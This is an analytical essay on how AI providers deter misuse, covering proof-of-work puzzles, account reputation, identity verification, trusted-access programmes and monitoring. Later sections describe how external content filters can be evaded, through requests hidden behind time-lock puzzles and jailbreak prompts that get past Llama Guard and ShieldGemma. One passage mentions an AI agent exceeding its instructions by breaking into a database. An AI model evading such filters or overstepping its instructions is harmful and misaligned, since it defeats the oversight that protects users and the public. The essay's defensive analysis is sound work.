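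With k = 22, a solution takes about 4.2 million tries on average. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second needs about 0.4 seconds, and hardware a thousand times faster needs 0.0004 seconds. Each extra zero doubles the work for both machines, so the second remains a thousand times faster. By chance, about one sender in seven will need more than twice the average number of tries. Back credits Ari Juels and John Brainard with the idea of reducing this variation by setting several small puzzles instead of one large one.

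In the email version, an attacker could spend a year computing solutions and use them all on the same day. A web server can prevent this by issuing a fresh challenge to each visitor. It can also raise the puzzle's difficulty, k, when it is busy and drop the puzzle when it is not. Back acknowledges that users then get service roughly in proportion to their computing power.

Puzzles add very little to the cost of using a model that people already pay for. Laurie and Clayton estimate that running a PC for spam costs about a dollar a day in total. At that rate, 0.4 seconds of computing costs about 0.0005 cents. The puzzle would have to run for 35 minutes to cost as much as the tokens in one scam message, which cost 2.4 cents. Proof of work therefore makes more sense where nobody pays, as with free chatbots, sign-up pages and ordinary websites.

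### The dispute over email

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton asked how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam, and whether honest senders could tolerate it. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, and calculated the required difficulty in two ways.

The first calculation assumed that spammers buy their own computers. At 0.005 cents a message, a machine costing a dollar a day has to send 20,000 messages a day to break even, and a 4.3-second puzzle would limit it to about that many. But if puzzles drove out cheap spam, the remaining spammers could charge more. They had once charged 0.1 cents a message, and advertisers making $33 or more per sale could afford that again. A spammer who wanted to earn a dollar a day per machine after costs would then need to send only 2,000 messages, so the puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds.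 That limit of 2,000 messages is 33 times what an honest user sends on average, but spammers would buy fast machines while honest users kept whatever they had. Even with puzzles designed to narrow the gap, the spammers' machines were four times as fast, which reduced the margin to a factor of about eight.

The second calculation assumed that spammers hijack other people's computers, which the two considered more realistic. A single virus outbreak had already infected about a million machines. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each of a million hijacked machines to 250 messages a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve for each message.

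They then checked these limits against the logs of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider on one weekday.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Messages per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Margin above the average honest sender | 8 times | 4 times |
| Honest customers blocked, by daily total | 0.62% | 1.56% |
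| Honest customers inconvenienced, by hourly rate | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because spammers compute around the clock, while many people switch on their computers shortly before they write. Laurie and Clayton had hoped for a difference of many orders of magnitude between what honest senders and spammers could do. With a margin of only a factor of four or eight, no single puzzle difficulty would stop spam without hindering honest email.

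The details date from 2004, but the method applies to any uniform charge. A provider has to compare the heaviest honest users with the abusers, and honest users of AI models vary widely in how much they use them. Anthropic's highest standard spending cap is 400 times its lowest, so a provider can't tell who is honest from traffic volume alone.

Defenders of proof of work replied that senders didn't all have to do the same amount of work. Adam Back wrote in an email to Clayton that he was using Hashcash to reduce spam filters' mistakes, by making messages with a solved puzzle less likely to land in the junk folder. He also pointed to a project called CAMRAM, which required work only for a first contact between strangers. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that such schemes might change the calculations, but said that the paper was meant to test pure proof of work and that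 the alternatives brought many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, went further than Back and proposed using existing spam filters to decide which messages should require work.

The most developed reply, Liu and Camp's *Proof of Work can Work* (2006), ties the difficulty to the sender's reputation. In the simpler of its two models, an unknown sender has to spend 350 seconds on each message. After 14 messages without a spam report, the required time falls to 10 seconds. If the filter then flags a message, the time goes back up to 350 seconds for the next 14 messages before returning to 10. Liu and Camp assumed a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest mail. In their simulation, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders spent 52.

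The scheme needs a much less capable filter than that, at least for catching spam. Under the model's rules, a spammer qualifies for the low rate only after 14 unflagged messages in a row. A filter that caught 20% of spam would let that happen about 4% of the time, and the spammer would still spend about 335 seconds on average. Wrongful flags matter far more. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of honest mail instead of 1%, the average for honest senders would rise from about 52 seconds to about 184. So a reputation system can work well with a filter that misses most abuse, as long as the filter rarely flags honest users. Switching to a new address doesn't help the spammer, because newcomers start at the full rate.

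Hijacked computers are still a problem, since one may have a good reputation until the filter flags its first spam message. Liu and Camp's other model, in which the work required changes gradually, is less convincing. They report that honest senders would spend an average of about 13 seconds of computing time per message, which is impossible because the model requires at least 50. Both models took some of their inputs from the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper, before they corrected an arithmetical error, though the correction did not change the crucial figure of 346 seconds.

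Clayton held to his objection in 2018, repeating in a mailing-list thread called *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* that the bad guys have more computers, some of them stolen, than the good guys, and that puzzles would stop only the least profitable spam. This still seems right as an objection to a uniform puzzle. Liu and Camp did answer it, but their answer gives up the main attraction of proof of work, because their system has to judge messages to set the difficulty. It can therefore make mistakes about meaning, and someone has to read the mail.

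### Puzzles set by what a query reveals

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), a team at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, tried to adjust the difficulty of proof of work without judging whether a request was harmful. Their target was model extraction, an older name for much the same copying that AI companies now call distillation. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, users had to solve a Hashcash puzzle before they could read a model's answer, and the puzzle's difficulty depended on how much their queries had revealed about the model.

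To measure that, the provider trains a group of separate "teacher" models on its own training data and has them vote on each query. The answer reveals little about the data if nearly all the teachers agree, and more if the vote is split. The system keeps a running total for each user and compares it with the total expected from an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The puzzle takes exponentially longer to solve as the gap grows. The original Hashcash program counted zeros in hexadecimal, where each extra zero multiplies the work by 16 and could raise the time from 20 seconds to more than eight minutes. The team counted them in binary instead, so that each extra zero only doubles the work.

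The measure works because people who try to copy a model often lack suitable data. Someone without images of handwritten digits, for example, may try to copy a digit-recognition model by sending it photographs of other things, and the teachers' predictions for those conflict. The team tested the defence against eight kinds of attack on four collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and photographs of everyday objects). The table gives the total time for a set of queries with and without puzzles.

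| Images | Ordinary user | Copier using unrelated images | Copier using suitable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74 → 84 s | 74 → 21,283 s | 59 → 67 s |
| House numbers | 833 → 859 s | 833 → 33,413 s | 278 → 286 s |
| Everyday objects | 148 → 182 s | 148 → 23,921 s | 132 → 163 s |

Ordinary users waited 3% to 23% longer, well within the team's limit of twice the original time. Copiers who used unrelated images needed 40 to 289 times as long, so the paper's headline figure of "up to 100x" understates the results. This separates the two groups far better than anything in the email dispute.

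The last column is less encouraging, because copiers who had suitable images and used them efficiently did no more computation than ordinary users and also made the best copies. Their copy classified everyday objects correctly 91.7% of the time, against 64% for a copy made with unrelated images. The defence therefore burdens the least capable copiers most. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that suitable images may be hard to collect. That is true for some specialised tasks but less so for language, where a copier can find realistic questions almost anywhere.

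Even after the large increases, the attacks cost little. The 21,283 seconds are just under six hours, or about 25 cents of computing at Laurie and Clayton's figure of a dollar a day. The most expensive attack in the study, which made 20 million queries using only artificial images, took 34 days of computing, or about $34. Those sums might deter someone from copying a digit reader, but a company copying a frontier model would readily pay them, and a provider would have to make the puzzles far harder to deter it.

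The team also tested copiers who knew about the defence and chose queries that seemed likely to carry a low charge. In most cases their copies got worse, because queries that reveal less about the model are also less useful for training a copy. A copier with many accounts is harder to deal with, since each new account's total starts at zero. The paper suggests setting the charge for each query regardless of the account, but leaves that idea for future work.

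Later the same year, an overlapping team studied encoder models, which turn an image or a text into a long list of numbers that other programs can use. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) reports that these are easier to copy than models that return a label. With 9,000 queries, the team made a copy that scored 76.9% on a standard test, against 79% for the original. The calibrated puzzle doesn't work as well for encoders, because they give no labels for teachers to vote on and customers use them for so many purposes that the provider can't say what a normal query looks like. The team concluded that a provider could still require a small puzzle with every query to prevent flooding, but would struggle to set the difficulty precisely.

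The second of these problems is even worse for a chatbot, because people ask it about everything. The method would also be too expensive, since the experiments used between 50 and 250 teacher models, and no company is going to train 50 extra frontier models to set puzzles.

### Puzzles against AI scrapers

The measurements from 2025 and 2026 come from websites defending against AI companies' scrapers (programs that download pages in bulk), not from AI companies defending their models. The best-known tool is Anubis, a free program that makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before the page is shown.

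In *Anubis*, a post from August 2025, Ormandy calculated how much computing a scraper would need to solve these puzzles. By default, the puzzle requires 16 zero bits, which takes about 65,500 tries, and a solution gives a week's access to the site. A free Google cloud machine can make about two million tries a second. Ormandy used the project's 11,508 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough count of the sites using it. On those assumptions, the free machine could get a week's access to all of them in about six minutes.

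In an online discussion of the post, a site operator called Symbiote described receiving over a million requests from more than 500,000 internet addresses, and another reader pointed out that such a scraper would need 500,000 solutions per site instead of one. Ormandy's machine would then need more than four hours for a single site and nearly six years for all 11,508. At a dollar a day for each machine, that comes to about $2,000 a week, which is easily affordable for an AI company but not for a hobbyist. But Symbiote thought the requests came from hacked computers, in which case the computers' owners would be paying for the electricity, as Laurie and Clayton had warned.

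In January and February 2026, Fayolle and colleagues ran a direct test by sending twelve tools to websites they had set up with different defences. Anubis stopped all three simple download programs, but none of the three tools that automate a real browser and none of the six AI agents. Even the three successes are little evidence that the puzzle's computing work deters anyone, because the simple programs can't run the puzzle's code and also identified themselves by name, which Anubis checks first. The experiment measured whether a tool could get in, not how much a puzzle would slow somebody who wanted a million pages.

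Some second-hand evidence suggests that scrapers adapted. In *Anubis for Debian Server?*, a message to a Debian mailing list, Andy (2025) passed on a news report that scraper bots had learned to solve the puzzles. It also mentioned that the code-hosting service SourceHut had tried Anubis and moved to a different tool. Site owners can make the puzzles harder, but only up to a point. In *Fighting bad bots*, a forum thread about the Haiku operating system's website, an administrator reports lowering the difficulty after visitors with weaker computers complained.

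*NGCaptcha* (2025) proposes combining computational puzzles with image tests that are easy for people and hard for current models. Each puzzle takes a visitor's browser one or two seconds. According to the paper, 100,000 challenges would take an attacker several days of computing, which would disrupt the economics of large attacks. At one or two seconds each, they would take 28 to 56 hours, or at most about $2.30 on a machine that costs a dollar a day. If the combination works, it will be mainly because of the image tests.

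More than a fifth of websites use Cloudflare, whose free Bot Fight Mode comes closer to Liu and Camp's idea. It gives puzzles that take a lot of computation only to traffic that looks suspicious. In the 2026 test, it let all three simple download programs through. Fayolle and colleagues found from their logs that it blocked only traffic from known data centres. Their own requests came from university addresses, which they believe had a good enough reputation to avoid a challenge, even though the programs openly identified themselves as automated.

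## The case for judging the account instead of the request

Cloudflare let those programs through because it trusted the addresses they came from. That trust was misplaced, but a sender's record is often more informative than a single request. A hospital's security team and someone who opened an account an hour ago may ask the same question, word for word, about how malware hides from antivirus software. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions for defenders, it argued that cyber tools are inherently dual-use, meaning that they serve both attack and defence. According to SecurityBrief US, the company concluded that access should depend on who is using the system, how they use it and what trust signals are available.

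Judging the account works only if the account reveals something about the person behind it. Two papers from the early 2000s explain why free accounts reveal so little.

### Why a name has to cost something

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two names belong to two different people when all it receives is messages. It can require proof that each name has some computing power, storage or bandwidth behind it, on the theory that one person can't do the work of many. Douceur proved that this fails in two ways. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the network admits can pose as about ρ participants. And unless the network tests everybody at the same moment, the attacker can create any number of names, because the same machine can do the work for one name after another. Asking existing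 members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem, since enough false members can vouch for more. Douceur concluded that, except under unrealistic assumptions, only a central authority that vouches for identities can stop one actor from posing as many.

An AI company can't make all its customers sign up at the same moment, so a puzzle at sign-up adds work for each false account but doesn't limit how many one person can have. But the company is a central authority, and it can require identity papers issued by another, the passport office. The number of accounts an abuser can open then depends on how many sets of papers they can get.

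*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, models a community that has no such check. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each player can cooperate or cheat. Over time, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Suppose two cooperators get 1 each, a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1, and two cheats get nothing. Everybody can look up a name's record, but anyone can drop a name and take a new one for free, so a returning cheat looks just like an honest newcomer.

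If the community trusts newcomers, a cheat can collect 2 in every round under a series of new names, while an honest player collects 1. The community can protect itself by having established players cheat newcomers. Each newcomer cooperates anyway, loses 1, and counts as established from then on. An established player who cheats another established player then gains 1 immediately but has to start again under a new name, and usually gets −1 in the next round instead of 1. That loss of 2 outweighs the gain as long as the player has a better than even chance of playing another round.

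Honest newcomers bear the burden of this arrangement. When an established player meets a newcomer, their combined payoff is 1 instead of 2. If 5% of players are new in any round, 9.5% of meetings pair an established player with a newcomer, and the community loses just under 5% of what full cooperation would produce. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. The mistakes matter because a community without them could threaten to stop trusting everybody after a single betrayal, but in a real community the first honest mistake would trigger that response.

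They also considered an entry fee. With the payoffs above, a fee of a little more than 1 makes it pointless to cheat and come back, so the community can trust newcomers from the first meeting. But people who expect to gain less than the fee from joining will stay away, even if they are honest. Like the penalties in the first section, the fee has to be much larger if cheating often goes unnoticed.

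Their third option was to give each person one free name per community, which they could not replace if they ruined its reputation. A trusted body would issue the names, using encryption that prevents even that body from linking a name to a person.

AI providers use a little of each. Low starting limits are dues, because every new customer gets worse service on account of the few who are returning abusers. OpenAI raises limits as a customer's purchases add up, which resembles an entry fee, although the customer gets tokens for the money. Its rule that one person can verify only one account comes close to the unreplaceable name, but lacks the encryption that would keep the person anonymous.

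### What a record adds to a filter

Once accounts mean something, a provider can combine an account's record with a content filter's score. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after = odds before × L

The odds are the chance that an account belongs to an abuser divided by the chance that it doesn't. L is how many times more likely an abuser is to send the text than an honest customer is.

Suppose a filter flags a text with an L of 100. Before the flag, a long-standing account with verified papers might have had a 1 in 100,000 chance of belonging to an abuser. The flag raises the odds from 1:99,999 to 100:99,999, a probability of about 0.1%. A new account that shares a payment card with two banned ones might have started at 1 in 100. Its odds rise from 1:99 to 100:99, a probability of about 50%. If the provider refused every such text, it would turn away about a thousand honest customers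 for each abuser among accounts like the first, but only about one among accounts like the second.

A single threshold for everybody is therefore wasteful. The best threshold depends on the account, and also on how bad each type of error is. If H is the harm from helping an abuser, K the cost of refusing an honest customer, and π the account's starting chance of being abusive, the provider should refuse when

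L > (K/H) × (1 − π)/π

The table gives the value of L above which the provider should refuse.

| Harm of helping an abuser, compared with refusing an honest customer | Established account (1 in 100,000) | Suspect account (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100,000 | 99 |
| 1,000 times worse | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 times worse | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

In the top row, the text with an L of 100 passes easily from the established account and just fails from the suspect one. In the middle row, the suspect account gets an answer only if its text is at least ten times likelier to come from an honest customer, and the provider might as well close the account. In the bottom row, even the established customer should get a refusal when the text gives no information either way. (The figures apply only to answers that would do that much harm in the wrong hands, so nobody has to refuse cake recipes.)

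The bottom row shows why a good payment history isn't enough to get help with dangerous viruses. A provider that wants to serve virologists has to vet them until π is far below 1 in 100,000, or argue that refusals harm them far more than they harm other people. Both arguments have some merit. If refusing a vaccine laboratory does a thousand times as much damage as refusing a curious reader, the laboratory moves up to the middle row.

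The account holder's line of work also changes L. Suppose that requests for exploit code make up half of an abuser's requests, one in 10,000 of ordinary customers' requests, and one in ten of the requests from a firm that tests other companies' defences. A request for exploit code then has an L of 5,000 when it comes from an ordinary account, but only 5 when it comes from the firm. A filter that ignored this difference would repeatedly refuse the firm's legitimate requests.

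The weak point is the source of the starting probability. A clean record is good evidence only if the provider would probably have noticed abuse. If reviewers have a 20% chance of catching an abuser each month, only about 7% of abusers go a year without being flagged, so a clean year cuts the odds of abuse by a factor of nearly 15. If the chance is 1% a month, about 89% go unflagged, and a clean year barely changes the odds. Much of an account's reputation therefore depends on how well content filters detect abuse. Someone who steals an account also takes over its record.

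### What providers ask of ordinary accounts

Anthropic may ask Claude users to verify their identity when they try to reach certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. It doesn't accept scans, photocopies or digital licences stored on a phone. A contractor, Persona, collects and keeps the images, and the check usually takes less than five minutes. Anthropic may still ban a verified user for repeated violations, for signing up from an unsupported country or for being under 18. A simpler check uses phone numbers. If a number already belongs to one Claude account, Anthropic won't accept it for another until support staff unlink the two.

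OpenAI's rule of one verified account per person used to be looser. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported at the launch that each identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days, so a patient abuser could have got about four verified names a year out of a single passport. Now OpenAI may block people who try to verify more than one. For businesses, it may compare the application with company registers or tax records and screen for compliance risks. Its staff can't override the result. OpenAI may also occasionally ask ordinary users for a government document, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

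These checks make a name hard to replace, as Friedman and Resnick's model requires. They do much less to show whether the holder is a chemist or a con artist. They therefore affect π mostly by giving abusers something to lose and by deterring people who don't want their names attached to what they plan to ask. How well this works against fraudulent accounts is a separate question.

### What the law requires

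Providers carry out most of these checks by choice. No general rule in US or EU law appears to require a company to identify the people who use a hosted model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as one of several options. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers, but the proposal concerned renting computing power rather than using a hosted model. Sanctions law gives American companies a reason to screen customers but does not require an identity check for each one.

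China does have such a rule. Its regulations on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover services that generate text, images or sound. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or an identity card, and withhold publishing features from anyone they haven't verified. The rule seems mainly intended to make published material traceable, but it also makes accounts harder to replace.

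The United States came close to an identity requirement through the mid-2026 export controls on Fable 5. According to Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, the directive suspended access for all foreign nationals, after which the model went offline. A provider can comply with such an order only by learning every user's nationality or by shutting everyone out. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reported that the government later lifted the controls. The episode left no lasting duty to check users, but a provider that already knew its users' nationalities could have blocked only foreign nationals.

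### Trusted access for security work

Trusted-access programmes take the argument furthest, and the three largest American developers all have one for computer security.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two, Blue and Red. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers early access to what it calls high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, and has more than 650 partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

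| Tier | Who can get in | Main proof | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo ID or business registration, an account of their security work, secure logins | Fewer blocks on malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of an established testing practice | Penetration testing and exploit development as well |
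| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | Testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | OpenAI's review of the organisation and its intended use | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |
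| Fairwind | Priority defenders | Background check on the organisation's security history and ethical record | Early access to advanced models; some partners also get Google's cyber models, which they can use in its code-repair agent |

The proof required for Red Team Access shows how a provider can rely on a reputation that someone else has already checked. A testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and evidence of client work from the past twelve months. Anthropic prefers public registers it can check itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

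Under these rules, an abuser using a front company would have to wait a year, then hire or invent two qualified testers and a client. That would make an account much harder to replace than one that requires only a phone number or a $100 deposit. However, most of this evidence proves competence, which a criminal may also have. If a skilled attacker gets in, the provider has given its least restricted tools to someone who knows how to use them.

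Anthropic also considers factors that an individual's documents can't establish. In October 2026 it listed reasons it might reject an organisation, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes. Honest people at such an organisation may still be refused, because Anthropic is judging where the access could end up.

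An approved account is worth stealing, so many of the conditions are meant to keep it with the person who passed the check. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and requires users to replace access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds staff background checks and company-controlled devices. For individuals on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI requires a physical security key with credentials that can't be copied to another device. Users who lose approval by switching off the required protections must repeat the identity check.

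The filters still apply to approved users. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious purpose. It also warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so an approved user still gets standard refusals until someone turns it on. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee admission, and customers can't resell their access or build it into a public product. Security firms can use Claude on behalf of clients, but Anthropic must approve each service separately.

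OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, and asked their holders to apply again. If a content filter misjudges one request, it can usually still judge the next one correctly. But when an identity check goes wrong, the provider applies the wrong starting probability to everything the account sends, and a fault in the verification process can cause this error for many accounts at once.

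### Trusted access for biology

The biology programmes admit fewer people and rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for vetted organisations, which must prove the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms include channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and it agrees to cover third-party claims if someone uses its access in breach of the terms.

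These conditions give part of the monitoring to people who have information the provider lacks. A laboratory manager knows which project a postdoc is assigned to and can notice when the postdoc's questions don't match it. But this monitoring is only as reliable as the laboratory, and several of the controls depend on the applicant's own assurances.

Members can use OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate biology. OpenAI offers a separate family of models, GPT-Rosalind, for frontier research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday scientific work, while Research requires a further review and includes the newest model. Discovery users get an older model with stricter monitoring, which makes sense if OpenAI knows less about them. Laboratories at US universities can apply through their lead researcher, but a university email address doesn't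 let researchers in one laboratory use another's approval. Select institutions can also seek less restricted services through OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards hinder some beneficial research.

Anthropic has been slower to open up access. Its announcement *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted places to research teams led by a verified principal investigator. It also said that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development, and that biologists and chemists would have to use Anthropic's Opus models. So proof that someone runs an academic laboratory could get them a free subscription, but not a frontier model's help with a virus. In the table above, the check lowers π, but not by enough for the bottom row.

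Anthropic is developing a programme with the US government that would give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls it the Life Sciences Verification Program and describes it as invite-only. Google DeepMind (2026) gives trusted partners access to its models to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats.

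### Misuse spread over many requests

After vetting an account, a provider can keep learning about it from the requests it sends, including those that look harmless individually. Suppose an abuser is twice as likely as an honest customer to send each request in a series. One such request raises the probability that the account is abusive from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, which shouldn't trigger any threshold. Ten raise it to 1%, and twenty to 91%, provided that each adds independent evidence. Real requests usually don't, because an honest security researcher working on a single project may also send twenty similar ones, so the probability rises more slowly. Even so, a filter that judges each request separately can't combine the evidence at all.

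To judge an account by its requests taken together, someone has to keep a record of them. Many companies had bought Anthropic's models under zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of prompts or answers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, and began keeping their traffic for 30 days. Banks, hospitals and law firms often work under rules that make 30-day retention difficult to accept.

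Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a detector has to compare traffic over time. Under its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can store their traffic in cloud storage that they control and encrypt it with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

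The public beta of Anthropic's monitoring system opened in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system creates a "Safety Case" when it finds a worrying pattern. This is an alert that the customer's security team can collect, and it contains neither the prompts nor the answers. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations. The monitoring can also catch an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for instance by breaking into an internal database. Pogorelec also describes a multi-step attack on roughly 50 organisations, in which one agent gave tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

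The system still reads for meaning, so it counts as a content filter under the test in the first section, but it judges a customer's traffic as a whole. It has also become a condition of some kinds of trusted access. Anthropic's security programme normally requires participants to let Anthropic retain their data, and on Amazon's Bedrock service the programme is open only to organisations that qualify for the new safeguards. OpenAI requires a similar system, Private Safety Processing, for customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention.

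The two companies differ on who receives warnings of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's version would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without exposing the underlying text. Anthropic sends its flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. That suits a bank with a stolen password or a rogue employee, because the bank wants the misuse to stop and knows its own staff. It would do little against a front company, because the warning would go to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic therefore has to judge such an organisation correctly before giving it access.

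## Can harm be recognised from the text?

If a front company has convincing documents, the provider has little to go on except what the company's staff type. Content filters always depend on the text, and critics object to this on three grounds. Cryptographers have proved that no low-compute filter can catch every harmful request to every possible model. Security researchers point out that an abuser can split a project into requests that each look ordinary. Finally, some requests are worded identically whether a vaccine developer or a weapons programme sends them.

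### What the theorems prove

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) considers a fast filter that guards a slower, more powerful model. The filter's developers can send the model prompts and study its answers, but they can't look inside it. The filter must also let ordinary prompts through, so it can't simply block everything. The paper proves that a good filter doesn't always exist under these conditions.

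The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future. The puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes to get n, picks a number r and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

To find the answer, a solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and does the same to each result, for t squarings in all. Anyone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. If t is a billion and a machine does a million squarings a second, the solver needs about 17 minutes, while the maker has the answer almost at once.

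In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request behind such a puzzle and hides the result in the random choices that produce an innocent-looking prompt. A model built for the purpose can recover the request and follow it, but a filter with much less computing time can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to hide something in, and that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and they make the puzzle look like random noise.

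The paper has several versions of the result. In each, there is some model and some attacker for which the filter fails.

| What the filter does | Computing power of the filters that fail | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects a prompt | Much less than the model's | Time-lock puzzles |
| Accepts or rejects an answer, having seen the prompt too | Can exceed the model's | Time-lock puzzles, and harm that takes far longer to work out than the filter has |
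| Rewrites a prompt to make it safe | Limited | A hidden watermark can survive the same rewriting |
| Accepts or rejects a prompt when the attacker and model share a secret key | Any practical amount | One-way functions |
| Accepts or rejects a prompt when the model has a public key | Any practical amount | Public-key encryption |

The result about answers covers only harm that is hard to see in the answer, though in those cases even a filter more powerful than the model fails. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm drop certain kinds of client. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to identify. Someone without training who wants a recipe for a nerve agent needs readable instructions, which a filter can usually recognise.

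The theorems also concern what some model could do, and the proof uses an artificial model that solves hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside. The team considers every possible model because a regulator or other outsider may have to filter a system it can't inspect. A company guarding its own model is in a better position because it can inspect the model. Anthropic's probe uses far less computing than the model it guards, but it reads the model's internal activations. The theorems about external filters therefore don't apply to it, though that doesn't prove the probe is safe.

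Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. This goes further than their proofs, which rule out a guarantee from external filters that use little compute, but don't show that such filters fail against ordinary abusers or that filters using more compute succeed. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), the preprint of the same work, makes a still broader claim in its title. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more careful about similar proofs on verifying a model's alignment, noting that they are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to check.

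The team also ran small experiments with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts and two freely available filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. Llama Guard let 34% of the prompts through, and ShieldGemma 79%. When the filters checked the answers as well, 20% to 23% got past Llama Guard at both stages, depending on the model that produced the answers, and 66% to 71% got past ShieldGemma. When the team disguised the prompts so that reading them took extra computation, Llama Guard let 66% to 88% through at the first stage. These filters are small and date from 2024, and the experiment counted every answer that got through, whether or not it would have helped anybody. It supports the practical worry about weak filters, but is weak evidence about the much stronger systems that Anthropic tested in January 2026.

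An earlier paper, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), bases its argument on the difficulty of judging meaning. It applies Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. A filter that has to decide whether a piece of code is malware faces this problem. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Even so, antivirus researchers have found malware hard to detect in practice.

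The paper's other proof does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a user may have a private code that can turn any text into any other, and the model can write in that code. Any permitted answer could then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that must also block disguised versions of forbidden texts has to allow everything or nothing.

The proof's logic is sound, but it assumes a filter that sees only the model's answer. Glukhov and colleagues say that it doesn't cover filters that also read the question, and that they didn't consider filters that use the model's internal state. Anthropic's current system reads the question and uses the internal state. The paper's proofs are now less relevant than its recommendation, which is to treat misuse as a security problem and use access controls and user monitoring alongside filters.

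### Requests that look harmless one at a time

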